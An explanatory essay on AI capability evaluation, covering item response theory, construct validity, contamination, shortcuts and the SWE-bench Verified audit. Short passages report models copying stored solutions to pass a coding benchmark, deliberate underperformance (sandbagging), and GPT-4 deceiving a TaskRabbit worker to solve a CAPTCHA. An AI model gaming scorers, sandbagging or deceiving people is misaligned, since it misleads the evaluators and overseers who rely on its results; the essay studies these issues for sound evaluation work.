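Let s be 10% and g be 20%, and consider a test of ten additions and ten subtractions. A model that has mastered only addition should get nine additions and two subtractions right, and one that has mastered only subtraction should get the reverse. Both should score 11 out of 20, or 55%, although their skill lists are opposites. The strict rule gives both models a 20% chance of answering 3 + 4 − 1 correctly.

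Item response theory can also allow for guessing. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a version with a third property for each question, a minimum chance c that even the weakest test-taker has:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice question with five options, c is 20%.

### Four theories applied to the same models

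In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jo and Wilson compare four theories in an experiment. They tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between one and seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on eight tasks. Four were simple word tasks from the benchmark LMEntry, such as deciding which of two words rhymes with a third. The other four, from BIG-Bench Hard, were harder and involved judging causes, recommending films, checking whether arguments are valid and spotting sarcasm. They used 20 alternative wordings for each question and shuffled the answer options where that made sense.

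Jo and Wilson estimated ability using classical test theory, item response theory, a skill-mastery model and a Bayesian network in which some skills depend on others. Averages and item-response estimates ranked the models in mostly the same order, but item response theory separated some models that averages could not, and it used fewer questions. It also changed comparisons between tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate at categorizing words and spotting sarcasm, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm. They explain that the category questions were harder, so the same accuracy on them indicated more ability.

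The skill-based theories also gave mostly similar estimates, except for social reasoning. The skill-mastery model could account for poor film recommendations only by lowering its estimate of an AI model's social reasoning. The Bayesian network included an extra skill, world knowledge, which affected the tasks on films and causes. It could therefore attribute many of the same wrong answers to a lack of world knowledge, and its estimate of social reasoning was markedly higher. Depending on which estimate they trusted, a developer might train the AI model in social reasoning or teach it facts about films.

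Jo and Wilson chose the skills themselves, as a demonstration, and do not claim that any of the four theories is correct. Their results show that the choice can change a diagnosis, at least for small models. Finding out which diagnosis is right would require other evidence, such as whether a model recommends films better when it receives the relevant facts.

### Shifts that do not average out

All of these theories treat departures from the expected result as random noise. Jo and Wilson argue that this is a reasonable approximation for people but not for AI models, whose scores move in consistent ways with the wording, the settings and the surrounding text. They add terms for these to the classical formula:

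φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

For question i, s(xᵢ) is the effect of its wording, r(h) the effect of settings such as the amount of randomness in sampling, and g(c) the effect of context, such as standing instructions. (Here s and g do not stand for slips and guesses.) A benchmark's questions are usually written in similar styles, so their wording can easily shift scores in the same direction. If that style lowers a model's score by five points on every question, then asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 will give a more precise estimate that is still five points too low.

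The experiment varied the wording and held the settings fixed. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the 20 rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on the model. On the original wording of the rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average over the rewordings, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored above theirs. On questions about causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it after rewording. Jo and Wilson also ran a brief check on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two OpenAI models from April 2025. The differences were generally smaller, at about 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

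Rewording the questions recovers the true score only if the rewordings resemble the natural variety of ways to ask them. Rewordings written by another language model may share a style of their own. Jo and Wilson prove that the bias shrinks as the rewordings come closer to natural variety, but an evaluator can't measure how close they are because nobody can observe that variety directly.

The average over wordings is also a debatable target. On the best-conditions view of ability, the evaluator should count only the model's results on the wording that suits it best. Jo and Wilson's θ is closer to what an ordinary user would experience, since users don't search for the ideal phrasing.

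Some researchers think this kind of analysis mistakes the purpose of benchmarks, which they regard as engineering tools. In their view, a developer needs a quick, standard number to tell whether a new version is better than the last. An average is easy to compute and explain, and what it measures doesn't matter much as long as it rises when the product improves. Jo and Wilson accept that this use is legitimate, but reply that anyone who uses a benchmark this way still assumes that some variation matters and the rest is noise. They propose stating these assumptions on a short reporting card, which they say need not slow anyone down. Stating them also reduces misreadings when people later cite the number for another purpose.

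The engineering view is persuasive when a team compares successive versions of one model using the same prompts, since much of the distortion may cancel out. It is less persuasive for comparisons between different models, because the rhyming results suggest that the same wording can make one model look more capable than it is and another less. It also doesn't support the claim that a model has mathematical ability, though people outside the engineering team often use the scores to make that claim.

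### Does the hidden quantity track size?

A statistical estimate of ability may also turn out to measure something else. Kearns examined this in an Oxford master's thesis, posted online in February 2026, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Models that did well on one subtask tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.64. Kearns applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that would account for such correlations, and found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the subtasks had in common.

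In a human population, psychologists might call such a factor general intelligence. Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size, since bigger models do better on nearly everything, and the models' positions on the factor correlated moderately with their number of parameters (R² = 0.47). Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities model", which treats size as a cause of the hidden abilities and converts the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory, instead of a straight line. This model produced three factors in place of the dominant one, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

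The results only partly support Kearns's description of this as the removal of a stand-in for size. A version with the S-shaped curve and no size term produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve appears to explain most of the result. The three new factors also still correlate with size. A correlation with size doesn't show that a factor is something other than ability, because larger models may be more able, and Kearns's own equations treat size as a cause of ability.

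Kearns also tested the statistical model's predictions. The model estimated abilities from 18 of the 19 subtasks and predicted the best scores on the remaining one, repeating this for each subtask. Its average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method that doesn't account for measurement error. The statistical model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Predicting from size alone gave an error of 3.56, which suggests that the estimated abilities contain some information that size doesn't.

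### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks rather than single questions. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped to write. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

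Models that have taken several benchmarks provide the links. Suppose one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one. The medium test shows how the two models compare, so Epoch can place the easy and hard tests on one scale even though no model has taken both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

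C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power, and reports a 90% interval for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment, because scores near the extremes provide little information about a model's ability.

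The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two. Each additional point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount, which depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

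| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Ten points on the index roughly double the odds of success on WeirdML and multiply them by about eight on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This follows from the choice of formula and doesn't mean that ten points always have the same practical value. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. A model's index value can also shift when Epoch adds new results, even if the model's own scores haven't changed.

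Index values are a poor guide to how a model will perform on a particular task. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, three models from early 2025 had index values within a quarter of a point of each other, at about 136. On a practice version of an American school mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning scored 22%, GPT-4.1 scored 38%, and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%. Their index values are nearly equal because the index averages over their strengths and weaknesses on other tasks.

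Epoch also publishes indices for particular fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low general indices, and that the index overestimates models that developers have optimised for the benchmarks. A better statistical method does not correct that bias if the bias affects most of the scores.

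### When every answer is correct

If a model answers every question correctly, its estimated ability under item response theory is infinite, because a higher θ always makes those answers more probable. Evaluators can get a finite estimate by adding an assumption about which abilities are plausible, but two models with perfect scores on the same test still get the same estimate. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them.

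*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether the way models reach correct answers can still distinguish them. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They called a question saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group all answered it correctly. They used item response theory to estimate each newer model's ability from its answers to the remaining, harder questions. They then tried to predict that estimate from the model's transcripts on saturated questions, using only those that ended in a correct answer.

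The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts for signs of greater ability. The researchers converted these comparisons into estimates using older models of known ability. Across 16 newer models and four fields, the average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. Estimates based on transcript length, writing style or ratings of single transcripts did not beat the baseline significantly. Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science.

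The baseline was easy to beat, though, because it ignored the usual improvement from one half-year to the next. A forecast that continued the trend would have been a harder test. Pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity, not in mathematics or science. In coding, it beat the baseline on all six closed commercial models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, even with the reasoning hidden.

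The method failed on models that reason at length before answering, which first entered the study among the releases of early 2025. Judges calibrated on the models of late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of θ. The average squared error for those five was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older type. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error but still left it higher than for the older type. An evaluator who relied on this method to watch for dangerous abilities would have missed much of the increase in ability.

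## When does success show the ability it is taken to show?

A statistical method can estimate a quantity from a model's answers, but it can't show that the quantity is the ability named in the benchmark's title. That depends on construct validity, which means whether the test measures what people say it does. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid.

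A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important parts of the ability. A test made up of short programs with one fault each covers only a small part of software repair. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the less obvious example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model's score on AIME questions would not predict its results with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that found a much wider gap. The analysis compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act, and none of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

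A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they differ from those of tests of other abilities. If a new reasoning benchmark ranks models in the same order as an established one, but a quiz about capital cities also produces that order, the new benchmark may be measuring how many facts a model knows. Agreement alone is weak evidence that two tests measure the same ability, because language models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, as Kearns found with the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Gains over time are similarly ambiguous. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* warns that a higher score on a broad benchmark may come from better recall of facts rather than stronger reasoning.

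### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues examined how researchers support the claim that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. They started with 46,114 articles, published no later than 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark of what language models can do. One expert coded each article with a detailed questionnaire, and a second coded a random sample of 46.

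| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

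Almost half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning is contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% consisted entirely of material that was easy to obtain. The percentages are approximate, because the two experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The percentages also describe what authors reported, which may differ from how well a benchmark works. A benchmark may measure its target well even if its authors never argued that it does, and a paper may define an ability carefully and then test something else. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

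Bean and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but were less confident that the same score measures logical reasoning. Calling a test valid therefore makes little sense without saying which claim it is supposed to support.

### Memorised answers

A model may answer a question correctly because its training data included the question and its answer. Researchers call this contamination. The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. When researchers did this for GSM8K, scores dropped markedly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

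However, new questions may also be harder. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models on ARC-AGI-1: MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. On the 400 public training puzzles, which some developers are known to have used in training, the models produced the right grid 63% to 89% of the time. They scored lower on 50 puzzles that the researchers made. But the researchers estimate that their puzzles are somewhat harder than ARC-AGI-1, so the drop combines the effects of familiarity and difficulty. Testing people on both sets would help to separate the two. The researchers only checked their puzzles informally, keeping a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues solved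 it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a question is new to a model. In the Sally-Anne test, the best-known false-belief test, Anne moves an object while Sally is away, and a child must say where Sally will look for it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports nearly perfect answers from models that reason before responding, including on two modified versions of the story. The paper notes that all the versions have the same structure, so the models may have recognised a well-known puzzle. A more thorough test makes the remembered answer wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a world in which force equals mass times velocity rather than mass times acceleration, so a model that repeats textbook physics will fail.

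### Shortcuts

A model can also succeed on questions it has never seen by using a rule that happens to work for them, as BERT did when it judged inferences by counting shared words. Evaluators can detect this by finding questions on which the shortcut and the ability lead to different answers. Harding and Sharadin's method of changing the input and observing the output is one way to look for such questions.

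*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs solvable engineering problems with flawed twins that have no valid solution. A model that recognises the type of problem and applies the usual formula will solve the original but also give a confident number for the twin. In two planned comparisons, the newer model rejected more twins than the older one in each of the five engineering designs, but five designs are too few for even a perfect record to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In eight replies, one of the other models noticed the flaw, but in five of those it still calculated figures for a state that could not exist, such as the forces left in a structure after a load that would have made it collapse.

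Failing on the twin doesn't reveal how the model solved the original. The researchers compared wrong answers with the results of specific known errors, such as swapping two kinds of stress in a pipe wall. Seven of Claude Sonnet 5's answers matched a shortcut of this kind. For two smaller models, most answers matched no error the researchers named: 24 of 25 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 of 25 for gpt-oss-120b.

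Another approach is to test separately for the skills a question should require. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) did this for questions about how objects move and collide. Most correct answers came from cases where the model had passed only three or four of the five subtests, and passing all five made little difference to accuracy. The paper infers that the models often rely on shortcuts. That's plausible, but the subtests might be poor measures of the skills, or some of the skills might be unnecessary. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would need questions that nobody could answer without the skills being tested.

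### Credit from the scorer alone

Some tests give credit for output that doesn't do the task. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks, in one of which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Presumably the right outcome in the tasks it passed was to leave the bookings unchanged. On such a test, a score of 50% is only 12 points better than doing nothing. Running a trivial agent is an easy way to find this out, and the same check works for other formats. Beger and colleagues asked models to judge whether each of five pairs of grids followed a puzzle's rule. On the new puzzles, MiniMax M2.5 got all five right 14% of the time, while a program that always answered "invalid" would do so 16% of the time.

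Testing a benchmark with a trivial agent won't reveal more active forms of exploitation, which evaluators find by reading transcripts. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after it found that some models had copied solutions from a project's stored history of changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A copied solution passes the same checks as an original one, so evaluators can't tell them apart by score, but they can see in the transcript which files the model opened. They must then decide how to count such runs, and METR has counted them in three different ways.

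A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide than a log of its commands. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions that the researchers had falsified, for instance by leaving out which component had to fail before a backup took over. Sometimes a model noted the problem in its reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. If written reasoning can mention a decisive fact that didn't affect the answer, it can presumably also leave out what did.

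### Correct definitions without correct use

A teacher can reasonably assume that a student who clearly defines a haiku would recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption may fail for language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like prosperous settlements.

Their argument starts from the ways of misunderstanding a concept. They define an interpretation as a function f that labels every relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and they write f* for the correct one. People's misunderstandings are few and follow a pattern. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone set S, with this property:

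if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

An exam built on such questions works for people because anyone who misunderstands the concept will get at least one wrong. It works for a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble human ones. A model that interprets the concept correctly on the exam questions but incorrectly elsewhere will pass without understanding it.

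The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write its own and edit others. The models got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong, and they misclassified about 27% of the examples. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55 because random guessing gets half of these questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to guessing.

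In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept. Later, without access to the earlier exchange, it judged whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so less than 2% of the time. So some models seem to apply a concept inconsistently rather than hold one stable but mistaken idea of it.

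The formal definition of understanding is stricter than the standard we apply to people. It requires f to equal f* for every example, but a poet who understands haikus will occasionally miscount syllables. The important comparison is between the error rates of models and people who gave correct definitions, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure the human rate. They offer examples of errors that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. A definition is also easy to memorise, which makes it a poor keystone for a model. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding several classification questions to the keystone set, but models that passed the longer test were only modestly better at further questions.

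Beger and colleagues applied the same idea to newer models and to rules the models had to work out themselves. For each grid puzzle, a model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge five pairs of grids, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first grid. The models did all five tasks correctly on 21% to 58% of the public puzzles and on 1% to 8% of the new ones. The broader test also changed the models' ranking. On the public puzzles, Kimi K2.5 produced fewer correct grids than MiniMax M2.5 (63.4% against 72.9%) but did all five tasks correctly more often (38.6% against 20.6%).

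Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. To measure the rest, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while five repetitions of a single test did so in 20.2%. So on these puzzles, most of the failures would have appeared through repetition alone, which suggests that GPT-5.4 is unreliable. Only the extra five points or so suggest that it handles some uses of a rule better than others.

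Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model's program was correct on the puzzle's own examples but its answer to another task was wrong. Those answers agreed with the program only 21% of the time, which they describe as models contradicting rules they had stated correctly. The low figure is less striking than it sounds, because a wrong answer always contradicts a correct program. The result does rule out the possibility that the models were correctly applying programs with hidden faults. But a model may have chosen a different reasonable rule the second time, since each task began in a fresh session and many puzzles fit more than one rule. The researchers also mostly used low reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have helped.

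The altered-physics test is a clearer case because its steps happen in sequence. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* reports that in both trials Claude Opus 4.7 failed, the model correctly stated a rule of the invented world, then dropped or distorted it when rewriting the rules for use. Each model had only five trials.

### SWE-bench Verified

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how several of these problems can affect one score. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. The model sees a user's bug report and the project's code, but not the tests that will score its fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the results. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%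 in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing a correct repair. For example, the tests for a fault in the tool pylint use a function named get_annotation. That name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault, but the tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other flaws. In its summary, OpenAI says that all the flawed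 problems have tests that reject correct solutions, but in its detailed account it also allows for flaws in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If nobody could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 83.6%, which is close to the best score at the time.

Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a setting called edit_only that the problem description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that the setting might have been added around Django 4.1, which suggests that the model remembered Django's later history. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem to test their recall. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini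 3 Flash all reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes, sometimes word for word. This shows that the models had seen the material, but not how often they used it during the test, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points it added to their scores.

A single score can therefore be too low for one reason and too high for another, so two models with the same score can differ in ability. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 problems, or 80%. The first passed 20 only because it remembered the solutions, and the tests rejected 60 of its correct repairs, so it can repair 400 − 20 + 60 = 440 programs, or 88%, by its own skill. The second relied on memory for 70 passes, and the tests rejected only 10 of its correct repairs, so it can repair 340, or 68%.

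This calculation is still a simplification. A model might be able to fix the fault in the Django problem as described and need its memory only for the name of the setting. Its pass would then correctly reflect its skill, even though it would have failed without the memory. The audit also didn't cover the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, which are the most likely to have tests that raise scores by accepting wrong repairs.

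OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

### Is behaviour evidence of a general ability?

People readily see intelligence in machines. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have warned that good behaviour in a test can lead us to credit a system with understanding it lacks, a mistake called over-attribution. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, restates their warning as a rule that success in a behavioural test is no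 evidence of a general ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present. One such reason would be a link between the system's words and the things they refer to, which philosophers call symbol grounding.

Rushing argues that the rule leads to absurd conclusions. In terms of probability, the rule is that P(ability | success) = P(ability). But people who accept it also believe that success should count in favour of a system that has symbol grounding, and that failure should count against one that lacks it. Rushing proves that these beliefs, together with the assumption that grounding makes a success more convincing, imply that a system is more likely to have grounding if it fails the test than if it passes.

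An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a system with grounding has an 80% chance of understanding language if it passes and a 60% chance if it fails. Without grounding, the chances are 20% and 10%. Under the rule, the result must not change the overall probability of understanding, so let that be 40% either way. After a pass, 80% and 20% average out to 40% only if the chance of grounding is about 33%. After a failure, 60% and 10% average out to 40% only if the chance of grounding is 60%. Anyone who followed the rule would therefore have to think a system more likely to have symbol grounding once it had failed.

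A cautious critic might say that behaviour is very weak evidence rather than no evidence. Rushing replies that this view either leads to nearly the same absurdity or requires success to be very common whatever the system is like. He rejects the second option because sophisticated behaviour is rare in the world, but it is less strange for language models. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so fluent answers to familiar questions may be common whether or not a general ability produced them. The critics' warning is reasonable for familiar questions, but it doesn't justify ignoring behaviour in general.

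Rushing proposes weighing behaviour by our best theories of what could have caused it, and revising those theories when a system does something they didn't predict. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate how likely the model would be to succeed if it lacked the ability. Suppose she thinks a model has a 50% chance of having some ability, and that it would pass a test 90% of the time if it did. If memory or a shortcut would let a model without the ability pass 80% of the time, a pass raises her estimate only from 50% to 53%. If new questions and a careful reading of the transcript reduce that 80% to 9%, a pass raises her estimate to 91%.

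The help a model receives can matter as much as its memory. In an early evaluation of GPT-4, METR reported that the model had deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Rushing notes that Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers behind the grid-puzzle study, objected that people had prompted the model heavily along the way. If a model that could not plan a deception would have produced the same messages with that much guidance, the episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 could plan one. Full transcripts and a second run without the guidance would help settle the question.

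## When does failure show that a model lacks an ability?

A failure is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with the ability would probably have passed. Suppose again that an evaluator thinks a model has a 50% chance of having some ability, and that a model without it would pass her test 9% of the time. If a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time, a failure lowers her estimate to about 10%. But if her prompt is so confusing that even a model with the ability would pass only 20% of the time, a failure lowers her estimate only to about 47%.

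### One success against many failures

If a model repairs a program once, without remembering the solution or exploiting the scorer, then it can succeed under at least one set of conditions, whatever would have happened with other prompts. The success may have been luck, but the evaluator can check that by repeating the run. Showing that the model can't repair the program is harder, because she would have to rule out every prompt, tool and budget she didn't try, and repeating a failed run gives evidence only about the set-up she used.

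Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much a row of failures shows. If n independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from asking which success rate, p, would leave only a 5% chance of n failures in a row:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30 failures, the rule gives a limit of 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts is within that limit and has about a 21% chance of failing all 30. In 100 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. To lower the limit to 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 failures.

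The limit applies only to the conditions she tested. If all 30 attempts had a budget of one million tokens, the limit doesn't apply to attempts with 30 million. The attempts must also be independent. If the harness saves every repair in the wrong folder, all 30 fail for the same reason, and she learns nothing new from the last 29.

### Possible causes of a failure

| Cause | How an evaluator might check for it |
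|---|---|
| The scorer is faulty | Put a known correct answer through it |
| The test makes an extra demand | Test the same ability without that demand |
| The elicitation is poor | Try better prompts, tools, larger budgets or further training |
| The model refuses, or has some other tendency that leads it astray | Read the outputs, or test a version trained not to refuse |
| The model underperforms deliberately | Train it on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps |
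| The model lacks the ability | Rule out the other five |

Checking the scorer first makes sense because it takes little effort and scorers are often at fault. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found serious flaws in most of the problems that o3 had not solved consistently.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to check for. A model with a reason to look weak could fail every time, so more attempts of the same kind would not help. An evaluator might notice an odd pattern, such as a model that solves hard problems but fails easy ones, or a new model that does much worse than the trend among its predecessors predicts.

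### Extra demands of the test

A young child may fail a reasoning test because she doesn't understand the question or can't keep all the facts in mind. Developmental psychologists call these task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas putting the sums into a story adds a demand, because the child must also understand the story.

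Hu and Frank asked whether such demands hold back weak language models more than strong ones. They tested 13 open models from five families, with between one and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training in following instructions. The experiment measured four abilities, each in two ways:

| Ability | Higher demand | Lower demand |
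|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern in a grid of digits | Write the missing digits | Give the right digits a higher probability than the other options |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Give that word a high probability after a question about what comes next | Give it a high probability as the passage's next word |
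| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

In one of the tempting problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people answer that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50.

Models generally did better with the lower-demand method, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The relationship with size was statistically significant for all four abilities except the tempting problems. The pattern did not hold in every model family, and for the Pythia models the gap on the first two abilities hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also tested one seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo, at ten points during training. On the digit grids and word prediction, the lower-demand method gave better results earlier in training. A developer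 who used only the higher-demand method might conclude that an ability first appears at a certain size or stage, even though the model has partly just become better at taking the test.

Guessing may explain some of the gap on the first two abilities. A model that lacks the ability will give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one about half the time but will almost never write the right answer, so it will show a large gap without having any hidden ability. On the tempting problems, Hu and Frank found that small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave much higher probabilities to other, stranger answers. This is weak evidence that the models can solve the problems. The objection doesn't apply to the grammar results, because guessing gets half the items right under both methods.

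These were small models even in 2024, and few people use base models directly, so the results don't show how large the gap is for current products. Later work suggests that neither size alone nor measuring probabilities removes the problem. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on 192 versions of the false-belief test and scored them by the probabilities they gave to two possible locations. In half of the versions, the main character is away when someone moves an object, so she has a false belief about where it is. In the other half, she watches the move, so her belief is true. In the last sentence of each version, she either "thinks" the object is in some place or "goes to" get it from there.

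The verb had a large effect. These are the results for the base version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters:

| | Correct with "goes to" | Correct with "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| The character has a false belief | 54% | 94% |
| The character has a true belief | 90% | 19% |

An evaluator who tried only the false-belief stories with "thinks" would conclude that the model is excellent at tracking beliefs, but would find it hopeless if they tried only the true-belief stories with the same verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people mostly say "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong, and that models have learned to associate the word with a contrast between belief and fact. To test this, they computed the difference in a seven-billion-parameter model's activations between the "thinks" and "goes to" versions, then added or subtracted it as the model ran. In stories with "goes to", adding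 the difference improved the false-belief answers and worsened the true-belief ones, while subtracting it did the opposite.

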